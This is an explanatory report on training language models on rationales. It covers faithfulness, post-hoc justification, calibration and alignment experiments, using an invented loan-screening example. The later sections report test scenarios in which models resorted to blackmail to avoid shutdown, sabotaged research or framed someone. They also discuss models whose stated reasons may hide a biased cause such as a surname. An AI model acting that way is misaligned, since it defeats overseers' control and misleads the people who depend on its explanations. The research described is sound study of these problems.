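# Fine-tuning language models on rationales: stated reasons, faithfulness and counterfactual audits

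## Rationales, and how a language model is trained on them

A rationale is a justification in words for one answer or decision, written by a person or generated by a language model. Developers can train a model on rationales as well as answers so that it gives a reason with each decision. Companies that use models to make decisions about their customers have grounds to want this. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes the aim as one model that decides correctly and explains its decisions in terms that suit the audience, whether experts or consumers. It is an open question whether the reasons such a model states are the ones that led to its decision.

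An invented loan application shows the parts. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen requests for personal loans.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Input (x) | Anna Kovacs, 34, asks for $15,000 over five years. Monthly income: $3,200. Existing debt repayments: $1,100 a month. The new loan would add $300 a month. Time in current job: seven months. Missed payments: none. |
| Rationale (r) | Repayments would take up about 44 percent of income, and the applicant has been in her job for only seven months. |
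| Decision (y) | Decline |

A loan officer would probably accept this rationale, but it doesn't show why the model declined the loan. The debt may have caused the refusal. But the model could have written the same text if the surname had caused it, because refusals in its training examples usually come with sentences about debt.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the network on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on examples of a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains the output the developers want, and training adjusts the network's weights to make that output more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces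 its own outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more probable.

Reinforcement learning is important in training reasoning models. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between prescribed markers. DeepSeek gave the model no reasoning to copy, and neither reward depended on the content of what it wrote between the markers.

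Supervised training needs example rationales for the model to imitate, and these take several forms. The simplest is a highlight, a set of words from the input that support the answer. In the loan application, an annotator might mark "$1,100 a month" and "seven months". A free-text rationale, like the one in the table, justifies the answer in the writer's own words. Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) and also found a structured form, such as a chain of facts leading to the answer.

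*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes work that trains classifiers to give more weight to the input words that people highlighted, and cites one comparison in which highlights helped a retrieval task more than free text did. But highlights can't express a reason that isn't in the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that in a dataset of personal attacks, annotators can't highlight the absence of an insult. An annotator also can't highlight "44 percent" in an application that never gives the figure. Free text can state such reasons, and it is what people usually expect when they ask for a reason.

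### The training objective

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, give the usual form of rationale-augmented fine-tuning. Developers start with pairs (x, y), an input and its correct answer. They add a rationale to each pair, which makes it (x, r, y), and train the model to maximize the probability of r followed by y, given x. Summed over the examples, the quantity to maximize is

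log p(r, y | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r)

The comparison model starts from the same network and uses the same training settings, but it learns from the answers alone, so the quantity becomes log p(y | x). Any difference between the two fine-tuned models then comes from the rationales.

The first term on the right-hand side of the first formula goes up when the model gets better at writing the rationale in the training example, and the second goes up when the model gets better at giving the correct answer with that rationale in view. Neither term connects the rationale to the computation inside the network that produces the decision. A model could do well on the first term by learning what a loan officer's justification sounds like, and well on the second by reading the application and ignoring the rationale.

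The order of the two parts matters too. In a *chain of thought*, the model writes its reasoning before the answer, as in the formula above. The decision can then depend on the reasoning, though it doesn't have to. Other models answer first. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, trained models to produce an answer, the word "because" and then an explanation. With that order the objective becomes log p(y | x) + log p(r | x, y), and its first term is exactly the comparison model's objective. The model writes "decline" before the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the decision. Training on explanations can still change the decisions, but only through the weights that both parts share. A model's stated reason for its own decision is called a *self-explanation*, whichever order it uses.

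There is a practical wrinkle. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so a rationale of twenty words counts for much more in training than a decision of one word. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, dealt with this by weighting the two losses (a loss here is a negative log-probability, which training drives down):

loss = α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss)

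They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on validation data.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) went further and made predicting the label and generating the rationale separate tasks. A prefix on the input tells the model which to produce, and training minimizes the label loss plus the rationale loss multiplied by a weight λ. The bank could then generate decisions without reasons. If it did ask for a reason, the model would generate one in a separate run, without seeing its own decision.

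### Where the rationales come from

People wrote the rationales in the early datasets. Camburu's group built theirs on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a label recording whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers saw both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they thought essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words. In one pair labeled as a contradiction, one sentence describes an adult in black who "holds a stick" and the other describes an adult who is "walking away, empty-handed". The worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

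The researchers struggled to get good explanations from the workers. Software in the browser rejected explanations that were shorter than three tokens or simply copied the input, but many workers fell back on templates such as "just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". The researchers had 11 percent of the explanations rewritten. In a hand-graded sample, 9.6 percent of explanations were still wrong, including nearly 20 percent of those for entailment pairs.

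Models can often guess the label in this corpus from the second sentence alone, because certain words hint at it ("sleeping", for instance, tends to mean contradiction). Camburu and colleagues trained networks that saw only the second sentence. On 100 test pairs, such a network got 66 labels right but fewer than 7 explanations. The shortcuts that worked for labels were mostly useless for explanations, which suggested early on that requiring a model to explain its answers might make it rely on them less.

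The same group built models in both orders. The answer-first model gave a correct explanation for about 35 percent of the test pairs it had labeled correctly. The explanation-first models, graded on all of the first 100 test pairs, reached about 50 percent, or 64 percent with an attention mechanism, and lost about two points of label accuracy. In these explanation-first models, one network wrote the explanation and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone, without access to the two sentences, so the label had to depend on the explanation. A present-day model that reasons and then answers still has the whole loan application in its input when it produces the answer, so the answer may not depend on the stated reasoning.

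Human rationales are expensive and can still be poor. In CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is given as the explanation for 529 different questions, probably by one annotator.

A larger model is a cheaper source of rationales. Hsieh and colleagues prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few worked examples, each with an input, a rationale and a label. PaLM then wrote rationales and labels for new inputs, and Hsieh and colleagues trained much smaller models on them. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in a similar way, asking it for a rationale and an answer up to ten times per question and keeping only the rationales that led to the correct answer.

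To create training data for a model that rates conversations, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, sent each conversation to three models with four prompts each and collected twelve scores and twelve explanations. They averaged the scores and had one of the models merge the explanations into a single rationale. That rationale justifies the average score, which may not match the score from any of the twelve runs.

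A model can also write its own rationales. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this with a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, tested on GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters. The method starts from a large set of questions with known answers and about ten examples with rationales. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question. The researchers discard every case with a wrong answer, fine-tune on the rest, and use the improved model to generate the next round of rationales, until accuracy stops rising. Discarding wrong answers acts like a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and Zelikman's group show that the loop approximates a simple form of reinforcement learning.

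Questions the model never gets right contribute nothing to training in this loop. For these, the researchers added a variant they called *rationalization*. They put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, let the model write a rationale that reaches it, and then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

Either way, the filter checks only the answer. In one trial in which some training examples kept their hints, the model was asked where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It reasoned that people wait for flights at an airport but concluded "train station". That was both the hinted answer and the correct one, so the filter would have kept this rationale. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the problem is worst where chance performance is high, as in yes-or-no decisions. Loan approval is such a decision, so a model that guessed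 at random between approving and declining would match the recorded decision about half the time, whatever rationale it had written.

Later developers kept the generate-and-filter step and used it at a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DeepSeek sampled outputs from its R1 model near the end of a long run of reinforcement learning and filtered them into a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and found that this worked better than its attempts to use reinforcement learning on small models directly.

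### Reasons written after the fact

In many of these cases, the writer already knew the answer. The e-SNLI workers, for example, were shown the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that this is common, and they note that a worker who is unsure of someone else's label can at best offer a hypothesis and may only be guessing. STaR's hinted rationales were also written by a model that had been given the answer. The practice continues in *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyze cyber threats. Its published prompt gives the model the correct label, asks for a short justification, and forbids the model to say or imply that anyone provided the answer.

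Two studies from 2026 show that such rationales differ from ones that a model writes without the answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model solve 935 math problems under two prompts. One showed only the problem, while the other added the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same model on each set. On a standard math test, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1 percent, and the other copy scored 78.9 percent. Showing the answer with a neutral instruction lowered the score by only about one point, so most of the loss came from the request to justify the answer. The second copy also learned to state its final answer early more often. Even when it was not shown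 the answer, it did so within the first fifth of its reasoning in 49 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for the first copy.

The researchers found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where the model picks an option and needs no derivation. A loan decision looks more like these tests than like a task that needs a derivation, so accuracy may not fall there either. That is only partly reassuring, because a bank that monitored only accuracy would then have no sign that its model had learned to justify its decisions instead of reasoning to reach them.

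Telling the generating model to hide the answer doesn't fix this. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed models that could see the answer not to reveal it until the end. The reasoning then contained fewer words from the answer, but the answer influenced it more, as measured by how much more certain the model is of each next token when it can see the answer than when it can't.

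A more basic limitation is that none of these rationales describes the computation of the model being trained, even when the writer did not know the answer. A crowdworker's explanation describes, at best, the crowdworker's reasons. PaLM's rationales are the output of a different network. STaR comes closest, but each round restarts from the original pretrained model, so from the second round on, the model being trained is not the one that wrote the rationales. STaR also selects rationales only for ending in the right answer, not for describing any computation correctly. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pick its answer at once and then write a justification for it, so it could choose in a biased way while giving unbiased reasons.

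### The case for training on rationales

The common case for such training comes down to four claims.

1. *The model decides at least as well as one trained on answers alone.* Zhu and colleagues report that adding rationales is becoming the default when developers fine-tune smaller models, and that one would expect it at least to do no harm, an expectation they went on to test. Shah and colleagues found that models trained on scores and explanations beat models trained on scores alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and task.

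2. *The reasons it states are those that moved its decision.* Marasović and colleagues call the explanations of such models "arguably more faithful" than ones added afterwards by a separate method, because they are intrinsic to the model. (Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision.) The argument is weaker than it sounds. That the same network produced both the decision and the reason does not show that the one came from the other.

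3. *What it says about changed inputs matches what it would do.* A counterfactual input is a copy of an input with one thing changed, used to see whether the decision changes. Take Anna Kovacs's application and turn seven months in the job into seven years. If short employment really counted against her, the model should now be more inclined to approve, and if someone asks it beforehand what it would do, its answer should match what it then does. This claim has no separate argument behind it. It is what one would expect if the second claim were true.

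4. *Auditors can therefore use its stated reasons.* Wiegreffe and Marasović list debugging and the measurement of bias among the things that justifications are good for. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, argue that rationales given alongside actions "serve as artifacts for audits" even when they are post hoc, since accountability has always meant judging the account that someone offers and not the hidden process behind it.

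Nguyen's group would therefore keep the fourth claim even if the second failed. Their experiment gives this some support, because fine-tuning on norm-breaking rules shifted the models' stated reasons from safety toward self-interest, and a reader of the rationales could see the change. But reading the rationale would not help Anna Kovacs if her surname had influenced the decision and the rationale mentioned only her debts. For an auditor looking for that kind of influence, the fourth claim depends on the second and third. The rest of this report tests all four claims, mostly against experiments from 2025 and 2026.

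## What training on rationales does to a model's answers

The first claim was that a model trained on rationales performs at least as well as one trained on answers alone. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets in seven categories, from arithmetic and commonsense questions to sentiment labels and paraphrase. For each dataset, they assembled 20,000 training examples with filtered rationales from GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, once with the rationales and once without.

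Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It rose by more than 40 points on the four arithmetic datasets, including 51 points on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and it also rose on two sets of science exam questions. Some of the losses were very small, such as 0.2 points on one sentiment dataset, which is no real change. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

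A loan decision is hard to classify because its output is one of two labels, as in QQP, but a good decision about Anna Kovacs takes some arithmetic on her income and repayments.

The losses don't seem to come from one particular training setup. When Zhu's group searched over learning rates and training lengths on three datasets, the QQP loss shrank to 4.7 points and the GSM8K gain did not change. Using rationales from other people's prompts or from two newer models produced the same pattern, as did training on several tasks at once.

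### What goes wrong in the losing tasks

A model that writes a rationale before its answer also does extra computation and learns a longer output format, and either might have caused the accuracy losses. To check, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale in three datasets with a string of meaningless tokens as long as that dataset's average rationale. Accuracy returned to the level of answer-only training, so the content of the rationales caused the losses.

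In a collection of 100 cases that the answer-only model got right and the rationale-trained model got wrong, the rationale was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and merely restated the question in 23. Only 2 had an answer that didn't fit the reasoning before it.

Some of these errors are debatable. One task was to label what a question is about. For a question asking what position Willie Davis played in baseball, the model reasoned that it was about a position and therefore an "entity", but the official label is "human being". In another case, the model classified a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as business, while the dataset labels it science and technology. A model trained only on labels can learn such conventions from thousands of examples, while one that reasons from the text may reach a different answer. This is a guess from two published cases, but it may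 matter for a bank, whose past decisions are also full of conventions.

### Calibration

Accuracy is only part of deciding well. A bank also wants to know which decisions to pass to a loan officer, and for that it needs the model's confidence to mean something. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the decisions it makes with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

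P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by sampling ten outputs for each question and taking the most common answer. If seven of the ten agreed on it, the confidence was 0.7. They then computed the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

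ECE = Σ (number in bin / total number) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the bank's model makes 100 decisions. It makes 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. It makes the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55, so the gap is 0.05. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. An error of zero means perfect calibration, but it doesn't guarantee a useful model, because a model that decides by coin toss, with confidence 0.5 each time, also scores about zero.

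On this measure, rationales helped on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where they helped most, the model's average calibration error before fine-tuning was 0.12 when it answered directly and 0.11 when it reasoned first. Training on answers alone raised the error to 0.51, while training with rationales lowered it to 0.06.

The researchers suggest that once a model gets a label right, answer-only training can still reduce the loss by pushing the label's probability toward 1, which makes the model overconfident. When the target is a long text, doing this reduces the loss less. They did not test this explanation separately.

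The two effects moved together. Across the datasets, the change in accuracy and the improvement in calibration had a correlation of 0.97, with this fitted line:

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.046

By this line, a task can lose about six points of accuracy with no change in calibration, which is how calibration could improve on 12 tasks even though accuracy fell on 11. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, partly because the arithmetic datasets lie far from most of the others, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation. The two measures are also related by definition. If a model is always fully confident, its calibration error is one minus its accuracy, so each point of accuracy it gains removes a point of calibration error.

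Zhu and colleagues think that task difficulty drives both effects, with rationales helping on hard tasks and hurting on easy ones. Of the three measures of difficulty they tried, the answer-only model's accuracy tracked the change in accuracy best (a correlation of 0.93), followed by the length of the rationales that LLaMA-2 writes for the task before fine-tuning (0.71). The length of GPT-3.5's rationales showed no relation, which the researchers think may be due to bias from that model's training data.

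The paper's fitted line for answer-only accuracy has a plus sign, but the argument only works with a minus. With the minus, rationales stop improving accuracy once the answer-only model is right about 84 percent of the time. A bank could use that figure as a rough warning but not as a rule, because a model that is already 95 percent accurate can gain at most five points but could lose up to 95, regardless of what makes a task hard.

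### Newer models

Zhu's group repeated the comparison on six datasets with Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B. Training on rationales still hurt every model's performance on some tasks. But these models are from about the same generation. Developers now train many models heavily on reasoning before task-specific fine-tuning, which should lead them to write fewer of the illogical rationales that caused most of the errors above.

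Later comparisons found more benefit from training on rationales. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared training on reasoning with standard instruction fine-tuning in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training on reasoning gave better results in nearly all conditions, and on open-ended math a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 14-billion-parameter model trained without reasoning. The exception was general multiple-choice questions, where standard fine-tuning did better at the smallest size and roughly as well at 1.5 billion parameters. Training on reasoning data only from math also left the smaller models weak on general questions, while standard fine-tuning on the same math data did not.

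*MechReason* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on mechanical engineering questions that span several images. The model answered 32.4 percent correctly before fine-tuning, 33.3 percent after training on short answers and 36.6 percent after training on reasoning. The gains varied by question type.

The effect of a rationale's style depends on the model. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026), training on one dataset of lengthy reasoning caused an 8-billion-parameter Polish model to lose abilities it already had, but raised an 11-billion-parameter model's score on a Polish reasoning test by 12.3 percent.

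Eleven losses in 18 therefore poorly predicts how a 2026 model would do. The finding that results depend on task and model size has held up better, so a bank can't assume the first claim is true. It would have to train both versions on its own decisions and compare them.

### Rationales from nurses and from a model

Language models wrote all the rationales in Zhu's study, so it did not test whether human-written ones would have worked better. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using records from Health Link 811, a telephone advice line in Alberta, Canada. A nurse takes notes on the call, recommends one of 12 levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately, and records a reason.

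The nurses' reasons read like guideline checklist items, such as earache with moderate or severe pain that the advised treatment has not controlled. For the model-written version, the researchers gave a language model the note and the recommendation and asked it to explain the choice. For a third version, a model rewrote the nurses' entries as full sentences without adding information.

Their training method has two stages. First the model learns to write rationales from the notes. Then it learns, at the same time, to predict the level of care and to write a rationale from a prompt that includes a level of care. Early on, the prompt gives the nurse's level. Later the model's own prediction replaces it in up to 90 percent of cases, because in use the model will have only its own prediction to explain. The target rationale stays the same even when that prediction is wrong, so in those cases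 the model is trained to write a rationale for the right level after predicting the wrong one.

The comparison of sources used T5-Small, a model with 77 million parameters, and 12 percent of the data. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level of care and averages the results, so rare levels count as much as common ones. The model trained on answers alone scored 48.8.

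| Training method | Model-written rationales | Nurse-written | Nurse-written, edited by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason2Decide | 50.1 | 50.8 | 51.1 |
| Distilling Step-by-Step (better variant) | 49.7 | 48.0 | 47.5 |

In the top row, the nurses' rationales seem to do slightly better, but the spread is about one point, and the nurse-written score alone varied by that much between runs. The first stage also used model-written rationales in all three columns. The bottom row is the cleaner comparison because it uses the method that Hsieh and colleagues introduced, which has no such first stage. There, the model-written rationales scored slightly higher, and the model did slightly worse when trained on the nurses' rationales than on answers alone.

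The training method made more difference than who wrote the rationales. On the full dataset, a model with 250 million parameters scored 57.1 when trained on answers alone, 54.5 with Distilling Step-by-Step and 59.9 with Reason2Decide. In both rationale methods, the model predicts the level of care without a rationale in its context, so any gain comes through the shared weights.

A nurse's entry gives the actual reason for her decision if it records the criterion she applied. The model's version is a guess, written by a model that had already seen the recommendation. Training on either gave about the same accuracy, so a developer can't tell from accuracy which kind of reason the trained model has learned to write.

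### Reliance on spurious cues

A model can also score well on ordinary test examples by relying on cues, such as the word "sleeping" in the entailment data. Camburu and colleagues' early results suggested that a model might rely on such cues less if it had to explain its answers. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this directly on entailment and commonsense questions in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained more than 700 models, with 140 to 774 million parameters each, on either labels followed by human rationales or labels alone.

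To measure reliance on cues, the researchers found the words that correlate with a label in the training data. They split part of the test set into easy examples, where following the cue gives the right answer, and hard examples, where it gives a wrong one. A model that relies on cues does much worse on the hard examples than on the easy ones. They also used two outside test sets that experts had designed to detect shortcuts in entailment.

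With little training data, rationales made two of the three model families more robust on entailment, but with more data they made most of the models worse on several of the measures. Results were mixed for the third family, T5, and on commonsense questions. Within a family, the larger model usually benefited more. The change in ordinary test accuracy only partly predicted the change in robustness, so a developer who checked accuracy alone could miss added reliance on cues.

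What the rationales said mattered too. One might suspect that any extra text helps by making it harder for the model to memorize the training data. Ross and colleagues therefore shuffled the rationales, so that each example came with an explanation of some other one. With 1,000 training examples, matching rationales raised accuracy on the hard entailment examples by 2.0 points in one model, and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. (Both figures have sizable error bars.)

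The researchers used several kinds of human rationale for commonsense questions. Rationales explaining why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Those explaining why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and a mixture of both lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer kinds to the same maximum length didn't remove the harm. This is awkward for a bank, because declined applicants often want to know why they weren't approved, which means explaining why the other option was wrong.

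These models are tiny by current standards, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the possibility they exposed still matters. Suppose the surname Kovacs correlates with refusals in the bank's records. Training on rationales about debt might weaken or strengthen the model's use of the surname, and the rationales would mention only debt either way.

### Reasons and conduct

The tasks discussed so far have known correct answers. Developers also fine-tune models on how to behave, and there the evidence for including reasons looks stronger. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models resorted to blackmail after learning from company email that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

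Kutasov's group generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, called honeypots, in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They sampled responses, kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did not use the unethical method, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent, although every training example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

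They then regenerated the responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses took the same kind of action but contained more deliberation about ethics and values. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3 percent, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1 percent.

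These figures are averages over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The 15 percent condition also included some reasons. In a sample response from it, the model declines to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity", so the comparison is between less deliberation and more. The extra instructions also asked for honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions, which may have changed the responses in other ways. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because some of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

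A smaller dataset, with only 3 million tokens, provides more persuasive evidence. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted. Training on this advice matched the improvement from the 85-million-token honeypot set, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The improvement depended on the quality of the responses. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act), the rate went back up to 19 percent.

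Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence for training on reasons, because Anthropic changed much else in its training over the same period. It also trained Haiku 4.5 directly on honeypots like those in the test. After the same training, the slightly earlier Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

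### Teaching the reasons before the behavior

A related method introduces the reasons before fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained open models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a text that sets out how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the behavior.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that justified the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One appealed to affordability and the other to American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The reasons changed how each copy extended these examples to new cases. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

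*Model Spec Midtraining* reports a more serious test, in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on responses with a chain of thought, without the midtraining documents, cut it to 48 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and 14 percent in Qwen3-32B. The advantage of midtraining shrank with more data, and in Qwen3-32B fine-tuning with a chain of thought eventually did as well. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the researchers said they had started these tests from models that already had instruction tuning, which is not the usual order for the method.

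Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the spec. They started with five bare rules and added either explanations of each rule or more detailed subrules of similar total length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules.

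Other developers have had less success with such documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional accounts of AI systems that choose well, including their reasons for avoiding the alternative. Another copy was trained on accounts of systems that choose badly. After reasoning training, the two copies behaved much alike in realistic chat tests, and in agentic tests neither differed on average from a copy trained on no such accounts. If the reasons in the documents had shaped conduct, the two copies should have behaved differently.

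The conflict with Li's results may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after training on the documents. Li and colleagues found that training on documents alone had a much smaller effect than combining it with fine-tuning on the behavior.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes applying a version of the method to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits improved every alignment test. Midtraining on documents failed for weeks, producing models that could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. It eventually improved most of the tests.

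So a model can learn to state a principle before it starts acting on that principle. None of these experiments tested whether a model can behave well and give a good reason that isn't the one behind its behavior. Training on deliberation might lower the blackmail rate because the model works through the ethics and acts on the result. It might instead teach the model to avoid blackmail independently of the ethical reasoning it writes. In Kutasov's main comparison, the extended thinking mode was off, so the "reasoning" in the training data was the explanation addressed to the user. The fall from 22 to 3 percent is consistent with both explanations.

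The cheese experiment shows that a reader might learn little about a model's values from its stated answers. Both copies trained on the same conversations about cheese, but one learned to value low prices and the other American culture, and a customer who asked only about cheese could not have discovered the difference.

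## Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The second claim was that the reasons a model states are the ones that led to its decision. Testing this means separating an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision.

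Anna Kovacs's rationale, which cites her debts and her short time in the job, is plausible regardless of how the model reached its decision. If her surname caused the refusal, the rationale is unfaithful. A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose that, by chance, the bank had more often refused applications that listed income before debts, and the model learned this pattern from the bank's records. "Declined because income comes first" would then be faithful, but no loan officer would believe it.

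Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. Reading more carefully wouldn't help the judge, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

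Explanations can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer.

They also argue for judging faithfulness by degree, rather than as all or nothing, for a given model, task and range of inputs. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

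### Three questions a rationale can answer

When someone asks why an application was refused, they may be asking about the person whose past decision the model learned from, the merits of the decision, or the model.

| Question | A possible true answer |
| --- | --- |
| Why did the loan officer in the training data decline? | She had used up her lending budget for the month. |
| Why is it right to decline? | Repayments would take up 44 percent of income. |
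| Why did the model decline? | The surname usually went with refusals. |

All three answers could be true at once, and the sentence about repayments would sound like a good reply to any of the questions. Most rationales in training data, including those in e-SNLI, explain why an answer is correct.

Researchers increasingly use language models to account for human choices. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three things such a model might do: predict what people choose, give a plausible rationale for the choice, or explain the choice by identifying what produced it. A model could do the first two without doing the third, by exploiting correlations and attaching familiar psychological vocabulary to its predictions.

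Even the person who made a decision may not give the real reasons for it. Wang cites an experiment in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. A loan officer's note could be a similar rationalization, in which case a model that reproduced it perfectly would still not explain her decision.

Before researchers credit a model with an explanation, Wang wants them to name the factor it is supposed to have identified and show that a system that only predicts and narrates would fail the same test. The evidence should suit the factor, and the conclusion should cover only the tasks and people studied. Suppose a model's explanation is that people refuse a gamble because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Researchers could then change what counts as a loss and see whether choices shift as the explanation implies.

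Those who train models to explain human choices have a partial reply. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, are a different group from the one that compared 18 datasets. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about a pair of gambles and then predict what share of people would choose each. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B pays $25 with 90 percent probability and $92 with 10 percent. The model got a small reward for correct formatting and a larger one for accuracy:

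reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

The model had no human explanations to imitate, and the reward did not depend on the content of its reasoning. It predicted choices on 1,462 new problems about as well as models trained directly on the choice data without reasoning.

The researchers then replaced the human choices with those of a simulated agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). After training on these data, the model's reasoning focused on computing and comparing expected values. A model that produced a fixed account of human psychology would have produced it for both datasets. Wang lists tests on simulated agents with a known mechanism among the kinds of evidence that could support an explanation, and in this test the model's reasoning mostly matched the agent's mechanism.

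The mechanism was easy to find, though, because the model already compared expected values before the training. The reasoning also still sometimes cited risk aversion, which the simulated agent didn't have. The researchers suspect that the prompt caused this, since it still implied that the choices were human. They also doubt that this kind of training can produce theories the model doesn't already contain.

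Even a complete success would have explained only people's choices, because a model's reasoning might describe those choices correctly while the model reached its own prediction in some other way. A bank that wants to know why its model declined an application needs the model's own reasons.

### The imitation argument

There is a general argument that training on human explanations can give a model plausibility and nothing more.

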